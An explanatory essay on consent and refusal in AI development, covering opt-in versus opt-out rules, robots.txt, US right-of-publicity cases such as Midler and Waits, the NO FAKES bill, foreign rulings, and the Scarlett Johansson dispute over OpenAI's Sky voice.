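# How AI developers treat refusals over voice, likeness and training data

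## What counts as a refusal, and what counts as respecting one?

AI companies build their products from people's recordings, pictures, text and personal data, and some of those people do not want to supply them. In September 2023 the actor Scarlett Johansson declined OpenAI's offer to lend her voice to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Eight months later she objected that one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, sounded like her. OpenAI replied in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) that Sky was another actress's natural voice.

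Most refusals attract far less notice. A newspaper tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to stay off its site, or a user asks a social network not to train on his posts. To judge whether a company respected a refusal, one has to know what was refused and what the company would have had to do to honour it.

### Consent, refusal and silence

Consent is permission that a person gives beforehand, for a stated use, while free to withhold it. Philosophers describe such consent as something that "releases people from duties" (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). For example, a patient's consent releases a surgeon from the duty not to cut them. Medicine also supplied the usual tests of whether permission is genuine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists as capacity, information and voluntariness.

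European data protection law is stricter. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a guide from the European Union's board of data protection authorities, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and is invalid if it fails any of these requirements. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, so a website that hides its pages until visitors accept tracking cookies has not obtained consent. Silence and scrolling down a page do not count as consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

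A refusal is a person's stated no to a use of their voice, likeness, work or data. The person may state it directly, through an agent, or in a standing notice to all comers. (AI researchers often use the word for something else: in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a refusal is a chatbot's response declining what a user asked for.)

Many people neither consent nor refuse, so a rule has to specify how to treat their silence. An opt-in rule forbids the use until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person objects. Suppose 1,000 photographers post pictures online, and 25 tell an AI company yes, 25 tell it no, and the rest say nothing. With the same responses, the company may use 25 portfolios under an opt-in rule and 975 under an opt-out rule.

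This is why the choice of default is so disputed. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that an opt-out amounts to opting everyone in. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office calls a duty to opt out "inconsistent with the basic principle that consent is required" for uses that copyright covers. But the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Office that a permissive default makes the creative environment more open.

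### Training on a person and resembling a person

Suppose a company trains a speech model on thousands of hours of radio, including one presenter's recordings, and the model's output never sounds like her. The company has used her data without reproducing her likeness, meaning the features by which people recognise her, such as her face, body or manner.

Text-to-speech models can also copy the voices of people whose recordings were never in their training data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes models that do this from a three-second clip. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) gives a rough measure of how well one such model does it. The model imitated ten speakers from its training data and ten new ones, and a speaker-recognition program scored how close each imitation came. The averages were 0.657 for the speakers in the training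 data and 0.668 for the new ones. The two groups came from different collections of recordings, so the small gap means little, but the model plainly did not need to train on a person to copy their voice.

A refusal that covers only training does not stop a system from producing output that resembles the person. Lee and colleagues expect that most people who ask a voice service not to copy them will not be in its training data, and deleting data does not help those people.

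A digital replica is a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A sound-alike is a voice that listeners take for a particular person's, although its maker used none of that person's recordings; it can come from a human impressionist. The right of publicity, which in the United States is mostly state law, lets people control commercial use of their name, their likeness and often their voice. Copyright protects works, and Hutiri and colleagues doubt that it will protect an artist's style. They propose letting people set conditions on how a generated work spreads, so that a singer could, for instance, allow an imitation for private listening but forbid it on streaming services.

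### A no that machines can read

Website owners can publish a refusal in a form that programs read. The usual place is robots.txt, a public text file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch. Here is a three-line example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about.html
```

The `User-agent` line names the crawler the rules apply to, here one of OpenAI's. `Disallow: /` blocks it from the whole site, because every path begins with a slash. `Allow: /about.html` allows it to fetch one page, because the longest matching rule takes precedence. No rule here covers other crawlers, so they may fetch everything. Every crawler may also fetch everything from a site that has no robots.txt file, which makes robots.txt an opt-out.

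Nothing in a robots.txt file enforces its requests. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that these "are not a form of access authorization". Crawler operators also choose the names their programs give, and the file provides no way to check them.

Even if operators always obeyed, the format would leave gaps. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, points out that the format cannot separate training from search indexing or state a price. A training crawler collects pages to train AI models, whereas a user-triggered fetcher loads a page because someone has just asked an AI assistant a question. A site owner can admit one and bar the other only if the operator gives them different names.

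The U.S. Copyright Office notes that in many cases copyright owners have no control over the platforms where their work appears. When a platform sets an opt-out or a permission on behalf of its users, this is delegated consent, and the users may not know about it. In European Union copyright law, the opt-out is a rights reservation, an express statement that a work may not be mined for data.

### Five situations

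An invented case shows how differently a no can arise. Ilse Brandt narrates audiobooks, and a company called Corvid is building a talking assistant.

- A direct no before use. Corvid offers Brandt the job and she declines by email. Corvid knows who refused, what she refused and when.
- A permission whose limits the company exceeded. Brandt once recorded a series of novels under a contract for those novels only. Corvid buys the files from the publisher and builds a voice from them. She did say yes to something, so the quarrel is over scope. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, imagine an actor in this position, who agreed to audiobook narration and whose imitated voice could then deliver hate speech or political endorsements.
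- A standing or machine-readable no. Brandt's website has a robots.txt file that bars Corvid's crawler, and a notice beside each sample forbids AI training. She has never written to Corvid. Whether anyone there knew of her wish depends on what the crawler fetched and who looked at it.
- An objection after use began. Brandt hears the finished assistant, thinks it sounds like her, and tells Corvid to stop. People who withdraw an earlier consent are in the same position, and in Europe a company that relied on that consent must then stop the processing, according to the EDPB.
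- Never having been asked. Brandt's brother reads poems on a podcast. Corvid collected the episodes with millions of others, and he has neither heard from the company nor said anything to it.

The brother has not refused, so a tally of refusals would leave him out, but his silence is weak evidence of agreement. One interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) knew that her data was probably training AI and had no say in it. Another, who did data work, insisted that nobody should treat her continued work as consent.

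A small experiment suggests that AI systems are less likely to allow unauthorised use of a person's image when the person has explicitly refused than when the record merely shows no permission. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gave five AI systems the researcher's own picture, a fictional company's request to use it, a licence record, and a rule that only valid authorisation from the person would permit the use. When the record showed no licence, the systems allowed the use in none of 29 runs. They allowed it in 5 of 30 when Ren added a note on where the picture came from, and in 8 of 30 when the note also named the company as copyright holder of the image file. All 13 errors involved an AI-generated portrait, as if a synthetic picture of a real person needed no permission from that person. When the record showed that the person had refused, the same kind of note produced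 no errors in 30 runs. Without the stated rule, the systems went along with unauthorised requests in 12 of 75 runs. Ren tested only one face and calls the study a pilot, and it examined how AI systems read a record, not how their developers treat people.

### Six responses

Corvid can answer Brandt in six ways.

| Response | What Corvid does | What Brandt can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Complying beforehand | Leaves her recordings alone and hires a narrator who sounds nothing like her | Nothing |
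| Stopping on request | Withdraws the voice after her letter | The months of use, and whatever the model retains |
| Undoing the use | Deletes her recordings and retrains the model without them, or tries to remove their influence | Any trace that survives |
| Substituting something similar | Hires a second narrator whose voice is close to hers | The resemblance, if her refusal covered it |
| Shifting responsibility to users | Lets customers clone any voice from a clip once they tick a box confirming permission | Every clone of her that a customer makes |
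| Ignoring the no | Ships the voice and does not reply | All of it |

Machine unlearning refers to methods that try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Blocking an output is a separate remedy. Corvid could stop its assistant from speaking in Brandt's voice without removing the influence of her recordings from the model. It could also remove that influence and find that the assistant can still imitate her from a clip.

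The situation limits how Corvid can respond to a refusal. It can comply before making a product only if it receives the refusal by then. Once Brandt objects to a finished product, Corvid can at most stop and undo what it has done. In her brother's case, the closest Corvid could have come to respecting a refusal was to ask.

People will argue longest about substitution. Brandt can fairly complain that Corvid got what she had withheld, the commercial value of sounding like her. But the second narrator has a right to sell her own voice, and Brandt's refusal cannot put her out of work. Whether Corvid respected the refusal depends largely on what Brandt refused. "I won't record for you" is narrower than "I don't want your product to sound like me", and a polite email may not make clear which she meant. It also matters whether Corvid chose the second narrator because she sounds like Brandt. If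 Corvid cast her before approaching Brandt, the refusal cannot have prompted the choice, though Corvid may have wanted that sound from the start.

### What a refusal can reveal

Deference means giving way to a person's stated wish because it is that person's wish. Refusals are a good place to look for it because the wish is on record and complying means giving up something the company wanted, such as a voice, a dataset or a launch date. If the company had no use for the material, leaving it alone doesn't show whether the company was deferring.

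How much a developer loses by honoring a refusal affects how to interpret its response. A crawler operator loses almost nothing by skipping one small website, so compliance there is weak evidence of deference and a violation is fairly strong evidence against it. Withdrawing a popular product is a much greater loss, so doing it is stronger evidence of deference, and declining to do it is weaker evidence against it.

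Fear of a lawsuit can produce the same conduct as respect for a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company cares about people's wishes and honours 90 percent of refusals, whoever makes them. Another cares only about being sued, and honours 90 percent of refusals from film stars with lawyers but 20 percent of those from hobbyists without them. If a company honours a film star's refusal, an observer learns nothing about which company it is, because both treat film stars alike. If it honours a hobbyist's refusal, the odds that it is the caring company rise by a factor of 4.5 (90 divided by 20). If it ignores the hobbyist's refusal, those odds fall by a factor of eight (80 divided by 10). Refusals from people who cannot fight back are therefore the most informative, but their disputes rarely reach a newspaper.

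Publicity also skews the sample. When a casting director hears a no and crosses out the name, there is no public record of it. Violations stay hidden too, because, as Hutiri and colleagues note, companies disclose so little about their datasets that rights holders struggle to learn whether their work is in one. Known disputes therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies honour refusals, and a rate based on them could be too high or too low.

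Motives are even harder to see. OpenAI wrote that it had paused Sky "out of respect" for Johansson's concerns, but Johansson said, in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), that the company agreed "reluctantly" after she hired lawyers. The withdrawal fits both descriptions. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* relied on documents, recordings, casting directors and the other actress's agent, who spoke anonymously, to establish what OpenAI had intended when it cast the voice. Few disputes get that much scrutiny. The motive may hardly matter to the person who refused once the use has stopped, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to predict how a company will treat people whom no law protects.

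To show whether a company respected a refusal, an account of the dispute needs four facts. The first is who refused and how, since a signed letter and a line in robots.txt differ in reach and clarity. The second is what the company knew at the time, because it cannot defer to a wish it has not heard, though it can also deliberately avoid hearing one. The third is what the company did, as distinct from what it announced. The fourth is what made it change course, if it did, such as a private request, press coverage, a lawyer's letter, a court order or a new law. Dates matter most for this last fact, because withdrawing a voice before a lawyer's letter arrives is better evidence of respect than withdrawing it afterward.

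## What does the law let a person refuse?

A refusal has legal force only where some law gives the person control over the thing refused. In the United States, the law on voices and faces grew out of disputes about advertisements, and it still protects people best in advertising. People can usually stop a company from printing their photograph on a cereal box. They have a harder time if the company uses an imitation, if few people know their voice, or if the imitation appears in a song rather than a commercial. These rules cover what a company publishes. Whether it may train a model on someone's recordings depends mostly on copyright and data protection law.

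### From privacy to publicity

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that courts should recognise a right to privacy. New York's highest court declined to do so in 1902, in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* Abigail Roberson had sued over the humiliation she suffered when a flour company circulated some 25,000 posters bearing her portrait without her consent. She lost by four votes to three because the majority found no precedent for the right she claimed. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the state's legislature passed a statute giving people the protection the court had denied Roberson. It survives as sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law.

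Privacy law suited people who wanted to be left alone, but it did little for celebrities who sold their pictures. A baseball player who had licensed his photograph to one chewing-gum company could hardly complain of exposure when a rival printed it too. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a dispute between two gum makers over such photographs, Judge Jerome Frank of the federal appeals court in New York reasoned that the players had a right in the publicity value of their photographs, separate from privacy, and could license it exclusively. He called it the right of publicity. A person who holds this right can also refuse to license it, and a successful claim compensates them for the fee they could have charged, whereas a privacy claim compensates for hurt feelings.

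### What a plaintiff has to prove

California lets people sue over the use of their voice or likeness under a statute, common law (law made by judges case by case), or both. Section 3344 of its Civil Code applies when someone knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, without prior consent, on products or to advertise or sell them. The plaintiff must also show a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose. A winner recovers at least $750, or her actual losses if those are greater, plus the profits from the use. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, which helps a narrator with a strong case find a lawyer but means one with a weak case risks paying the company's fees. The statute exempts uses in news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns.

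To win the common-law claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity, gained some advantage from the use, did not have her consent, and harmed her by it. "Identity" is broader than any term in the statute's list. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the game-show host Vanna White sued over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blond wig and gown beside a letter board. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected her statutory claim because the robot was not her "likeness", but it let the common-law claim go ahead.

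New York's right of publicity exists only in statute. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets the person sue for damages and for an order to stop the use, and it has covered voices since 1995. The state's highest court recognises no common-law right of publicity, so a plaintiff has no such claim if the statute's words don't cover the complaint.

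Both states have opt-in rules, so a company needs permission even from someone who has never refused. Suppose that Corvid, the invented company, played recordings of Ilse Brandt and her brother in a commercial. Brandt had turned Corvid down, and her brother had never heard from it, but they would have much the same claim. Her refusal would matter if a court considered what the company knew or intended.

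### *Midler v. Ford*

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, planned a series of television commercials around hit songs of the 1970s. It hired sound-alikes when it could not get the original singers. An agency employee phoned Bette Midler's manager to ask whether she would sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded. The manager declined after learning that it was for a commercial.

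The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backing vocals for Midler for about ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like the record. She imitated it well enough that people who knew Midler's singing thought they were hearing Midler in the commercial. The agency had a licence from the song's copyright owner and did not use Midler's name or picture.

The trial judge compared the agency's conduct to a thief's, but he found no law against it and ruled for Ford and the agency without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed his ruling in 1988. Judge John Noonan, who wrote the opinion, considered the possible legal grounds and rejected most of them.

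He began with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which he reasoned covers much imitation in the media when the purpose is to inform or entertain, but not a use that merely exploits the person. Copyright law gave Midler no claim, since anyone may imitate a recording and a voice cannot be copyrighted, but it did not block her case, because she was claiming something more personal than a song. Her unfair competition claim failed because she did not compete with a car commercial. Her claim under Section 3344 also failed, because the voice on the tape was Hedwig's and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image.

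That left the common law, under which the same court had let a racing driver sue over a cigarette advertisement that showed his car, in *Motschenbacher v. R. J. Reynolds* (1974). Viewers could not make out his face but could identify him from the car's markings. Noonan thought a voice was at least as personal as those markings. He concluded that a seller commits a civil wrong in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, but that not every imitation of a voice in advertising would qualify. The trial judge later dismissed the claim against Ford, and in 1989 a jury awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

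This rule doesn't require a refusal, so a singer the agency had never approached could sue on the same terms as Midler. The phone call mattered as evidence because it made it very hard for the agency to argue that the resemblance was accidental. Noonan also asked why the agency would have approached Midler if her voice had no value to it. He measured that value by what she could have charged to sing the commercial herself.

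### *Waits v. Frito-Lay*

Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, refused to do commercials and had said so publicly. In 1988 Tracy-Locke, the agency for the snack company Frito-Lay, wanted a radio commercial for a new corn chip in the manner of one of his songs. It auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate him closely. Carter warned the agency's staff of Waits's policy, and a lawyer warned the agency that it might be sued, since the Ninth Circuit had just decided *Midler*. The agency also recorded a version without the imitation, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's, and the agency promised to cover any legal costs.

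The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation. It added $100,000 under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, for implying that he endorsed the product. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit upheld everything except the $100,000, which it struck out because it paid him twice for one injury. It accepted the punitive award because the defendants had gone ahead in conscious disregard of a right they knew he probably had. Waits's refusal weighed heavily against a company that had heard of it, even though he had not addressed it to anyone in particular.

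### What the two cases leave open

Neither case protects an ordinary voice from imitation. The trial judge in *Waits* told the jury that a singer's voice is widely known if a large number of people know it across a relatively large area. An audiobook narrator with a few thousand loyal listeners would struggle to meet that test. She could sue under section 3344 if a company used her own recordings to sell something, however obscure she was, but she would probably have no claim if it hired a mimic.

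A cloned voice does not fit clearly into either category. A company makes it from a person's recordings, but it speaks sentences that the person never recorded. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit read "voice" in section 3344 as the plaintiff's own voice and had no reason to consider a synthetic one. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors suing an AI voice company raise the equivalent question under New York law.

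The rule in *Midler* also doesn't cover unintended resemblance, because it requires deliberate imitation. A company that cast an actress for her own voice, without thinking of the star she resembles, has not imitated anyone. But intention is hard to prove without documents, and few plaintiffs have evidence as clear as the phone call in Midler's case. The former radio host David Greene is suing Google over a synthetic voice that he says resembles his, and a dispute like that can depend largely on what the developers intended.

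Uses outside advertising are the hardest to refuse, because the First Amendment limits what a state can forbid in expressive works such as films, novels and songs. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a case about T-shirts with a charcoal portrait of the Three Stooges, California's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects an artist's use of a celebrity's image only if he adds enough of his own to transform it. Saderup lost because his drawings, though skilful, were literal. Under that test, an AI song that copies a singer's voice as closely as possible looks vulnerable to a claim, but courts balance the interests case by case, so people have little certainty before they sue.

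### The newer state laws

Tennessee closed some of these gaps with the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024. The Act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, famous or not, and it covers simulations as well as real recordings. Anyone who makes such a voice available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it is liable, even outside advertising. So is anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. The Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

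California and New York focused on performers' contracts, where a person may give up the power to refuse by signing a broad clause. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a clause that lets an employer use a digital replica is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires. New York has applied nearly the same test since the same month. An actor who signs away "all uses in any medium now known or later devised" without such representation can therefore still refuse a synthetic performance that replaces his own.

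California and New York also let heirs refuse on behalf of the dead. A second California law, which took effect in January 2025, requires the heirs' consent to use a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording for 70 years after the death. A 2020 New York law that covers digital replicas of performers gives heirs control for 40 years.

### The NO FAKES Act

A person's rights still vary by state. The most ambitious attempt at a national rule is the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), a U.S. Senate bill led by Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn that has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and reported an amended text six days later.

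The bill would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person, in a work where that person did not perform. A real performance also counts if someone has materially altered its fundamental character. The right would not depend on the person's fame or on how the replica was made, so a voice copied from a three-second clip would count as much as one trained on a hundred hours of recordings. Hedwig's singing would not count because no computer generated it, so Midler would still have to rely on the common law.

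The right would belong to the person for life. She could license it but not sell it outright, and creditors could not seize it in a bankruptcy. A licence would have to be in writing, signed by her and reasonably specific about the intended uses, and it could last at most ten years. If Brandt signed for 25 years at the age of 30, the licence would be valid only until she was 40. A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from all of these limits. After a licence expired, a company could keep using a replica in a recording or film it had made under that licence, as long as it kept to the original terms.

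After death the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they had recently put the voice or likeness to authorised public use, which would include selling an old recording.

#### Who would be liable

*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica. The reported text is narrower and imposes liability only for making the replica available to the public. Cloning a voice without releasing the result would not break the proposed law, and neither would training a model on someone's recordings.

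The bill also covers tools, but only those aimed at particular people. A product is unlawful if its maker designed it primarily to copy a specific, identified person without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if the maker promotes it for that purpose. An unauthorized app called "Sing Like Ilse Brandt" would be unlawful. A general voice cloner that can copy anyone would not, and the bill expressly exempts its maker from liability for the replicas that customers publish. A company that leaves permission to its users, by asking them to tick a box confirming they have it, would be fairly safe.

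A company that publishes a replica itself is liable only if it actually knows that the person did not authorise the replica, or deliberately avoids finding out. A refusal can give the company that knowledge. If Corvid released an assistant whose synthetic voice was recognisably Brandt's and she wrote to object, Corvid could hardly claim ignorance after her letter. But a company that does not count as an online service under the bill escapes liability if it withdraws the replica as soon as is feasible after learning of the problem. Corvid could use the voice for months, stop when the letter came and owe Brandt nothing, unless she could prove that it had known earlier. An earlier email from Corvid offering her the job would help her prove this, much as the phone call helped Midler.

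The committee added a rule on accidental resemblance. A publisher is not liable if the likeness is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either lacks public recognition or has a voice or appearance without commercial value. This exemption would not apply to a film star, although she would still have to prove knowledge. The text does not settle what happens when a little-known actress licenses a replica of her own natural voice and the public takes it for a star's. A court would have to decide whether one synthetic voice can be readily identifiable as both women.

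#### Notice, takedown and counter-notice

Most replicas reach the public through platforms that host what users upload. For these platforms, the bill adapts the procedure that copyright owners use under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. If a stranger posts a reading in a clone of Brandt's voice, Brandt can send the platform a signed notice that identifies her and the clip. The notice must state in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The platform must then take the clip down as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, and tell both her and the uploader.

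A site that mainly hosts users' uploads must then remove later uploads of the same material, which it detects by digital fingerprint, an identifier unique to one file or recording. Brandt therefore doesn't have to report the same clip every week. Copies that were already online when she complained still need their own notices, and a fingerprint precise enough never to flag the wrong clip may well miss an edited one. The platform has no other duty to monitor what people post.

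The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, which the 2026 version introduced. He must sign it by hand before a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless Brandt sues first. Donaldson describes the restoration as automatic, but the text applies to a platform that "opts to" restore the material. A cautious platform could therefore leave the clip down permanently.

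A platform that follows the procedure is not liable for its users' replicas. One that ignores it cannot rely on Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from most suits over users' posts. That shield does not cover intellectual property, and the bill classes the new right as intellectual property. Successful plaintiffs would recover their losses and the defendant's profits, or these sums if they are greater:

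| Defendant | Publishing a replica | Supplying an unlawful tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the procedure | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

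Plaintiffs who win would also recover their legal fees, and courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. These sums might make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take a hobbyist's case. The minimum award under California's statute is $750.

#### Exceptions and state law

The NO FAKES bill excludes replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage when the replica is relevant to the subject. It excludes documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. It also excludes commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* notes a further exclusion, new in 2026, for nonprofit libraries and archives and for accredited educational institutions acting without a commercial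 purpose. Labelling a replica "made with AI" is not a defence under the bill.

Federal law would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. But it would leave in place state statutes and common law that existed on 2 January 2025, along with state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Donaldson gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive, and by the same reasoning so would the rule in *Midler* and the California and New York contract laws. States could do less from then on. Ohio, for example, could no longer pass a law giving singers a stronger right against AI songs than the federal one.

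Liability under the new right would cover only conduct after enactment and, where a contract governs the use, only contracts signed after enactment. The ten-year limit would therefore not protect a narrator who signed a broad licence in 2022.

### The dispute over free speech

Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill in *Tell Congress*. She argued that it misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas and adds another layer of internet censorship. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that several senators had narrower concerns. Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns in committee, and Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations on platforms, but all four let the bill through.

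On 30 September 2026, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico's reporting, says Cruz objected in person. He asked whether the law might catch satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and targets online scams that would be illegal offline. Coons said hearings and committee work had made it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there is. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text. The bill did not pass that day, but an ordinary vote was still possible. As of June, the House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill.

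The sponsors have the stronger argument on liability. *The Onion* would have a strong defence in court because the bill explicitly excludes satire, and so would most people who share an obvious joke about a politician. The critics' worry is more convincing for takedowns, because a platform has to decide about a clip long before any judge does.

If a platform's reviewer thinks a reported clip is 90 percent likely to be lawful parody, leaving it up carries a one-in-ten risk of paying at least $25,000, an expected cost of $2,500 before legal fees. Removing the clip costs the platform almost nothing, since the bill gives the uploader no claim against a platform that removes lawful material. The bill reduces the penalty for a platform that reasonably believes a clip is not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believes the clip is both a replica and a parody, which is the harder and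 probably more common case.

The procedure is also easier for the person who complains than for the uploader. The complainant can sign a notice electronically, but the uploader must visit a notary and disclose an address. The complainant can have a court clerk issue a subpoena for an anonymous uploader's identity. The clerk must issue it if the papers are in order, and no judge has to consider first whether the clip was satire.

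To deter abuse, the sponsors included a penalty of at least $25,000 for anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip in a notice. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. The copyright procedure has no such minimum. The penalty could deter a politician's staff from reporting every unflattering parody, but it works only if uploaders sue, and a teenager whose joke video was taken down is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Making a counter-notice as easy to send as a notice would address much of the objection without weakening anyone's right to refuse a replica.

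C4IP, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, argues in its *Fact Check* (2026) that the NO FAKES Act would protect innovation, not stifle it. The RIAA, the music industry's lobby, says in IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that AI developers are among the bill's backers. Their support is less surprising given that the bill exempts general-purpose tools and does not cover training.

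### Other countries

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to add this protection to its Copyright Act. Its draft would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. It also contained a separate rule for performers. As in the American bill, the right would cover ordinary people as well as celebrities. The draft exempted satire and parody unless the imitation amounted to seriously harmful misinformation.

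Japanese law has a test closer to the older American one. In 2012 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on a case against a magazine that had printed photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady beside an article on losing weight with their dance routines. The court recognised a right of publicity, but limited it to uses whose sole purpose is to exploit a person's power to attract customers, such as advertising or merchandise. It ruled for the magazine because the photographs supported the article.

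German courts rely on a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for a dubbing actor known as the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber narrated two videos with an AI imitation of his voice. The court treated the AI imitation the same as a human mimic's and awarded €4,000, its estimate of the licence fee for the two videos. Awards on this scale compensate the actor but do little to deter others, because a company that pays only what it would have paid anyway has little reason to ask first. The punitive damages in *Waits* made that case a stronger deterrent.

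China's Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying its rules on portraits. The Beijing Internet Court applied this protection to AI in April 2024, in a case much like Brandt's second situation, where a company goes beyond the permission it was given. A voice artist named Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company passed them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice and put it on sale. The defendants argued that the copyright owner had given permission.

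The court found that listeners could connect the synthetic voice with Yin by its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. It held that only Yin could license an AI version of the voice, and that the media company's copyright in the recordings did not include that right. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

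## What happened when companies built voices that sounded like people who had not agreed?

In the Beijing case nobody disputed whose recordings the software company had used, so the court only had to decide what Yin had permitted. Disputes in the United States are often harder to resolve, because OpenAI and Google both say they hired somebody else, and the proof is in company files. Scarlett Johansson had turned OpenAI down before it released the voice called Sky. Two voice actors who are suing Lovo had agreed to something, but they say the company did much more than that. The broadcaster David Greene says Google never asked him.

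### Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI's Sky

Sky was one of five voices that OpenAI released with ChatGPT's voice feature in September 2023. OpenAI says its casting directors advertised for actors that May, received more than 400 submissions in under a week and cut them to 14, from which the company picked five. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Scarlett Johansson after the five had recorded. She was an obvious person to ask because she had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*, which Altman had praised publicly.

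| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Casting call for ChatGPT's voices | OpenAI; reporters later saw the flyer |
| June and July 2023 | Sky's actress and four others record in San Francisco | OpenAI |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman offers Johansson a job as a ChatGPT voice | Both sides; the exact date is OpenAI's |
| About 18 September 2023 | Johansson declines through her agent | Both sides; the exact date is OpenAI's |
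| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases Sky and the other four voices | Public record |
| 10 or 11 May 2024 | Altman asks whether she will reconsider | Both sides; OpenAI gives the earlier date, Johansson says two days before the demonstration |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates its GPT-4o model speaking as Sky, and Altman posts the single word "her" | Public record |
| Following days | Johansson's lawyers send two letters | Johansson |
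| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI announces that it is pausing Sky | Public record |

Johansson published her account on 20 May. She wrote that Altman had told her people would find her voice comforting and that she could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative workers. She declined for personal reasons. When she heard the demonstration, she was shocked and angry that he would pursue a voice so similar to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. She took his one-word post as a hint that the resemblance was intentional. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made Sky, and she said this was why OpenAI took the voice down.

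Altman replied that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble Johansson and had cast Sky's voice actress before contacting Johansson. He also apologised to Johansson for not communicating better.

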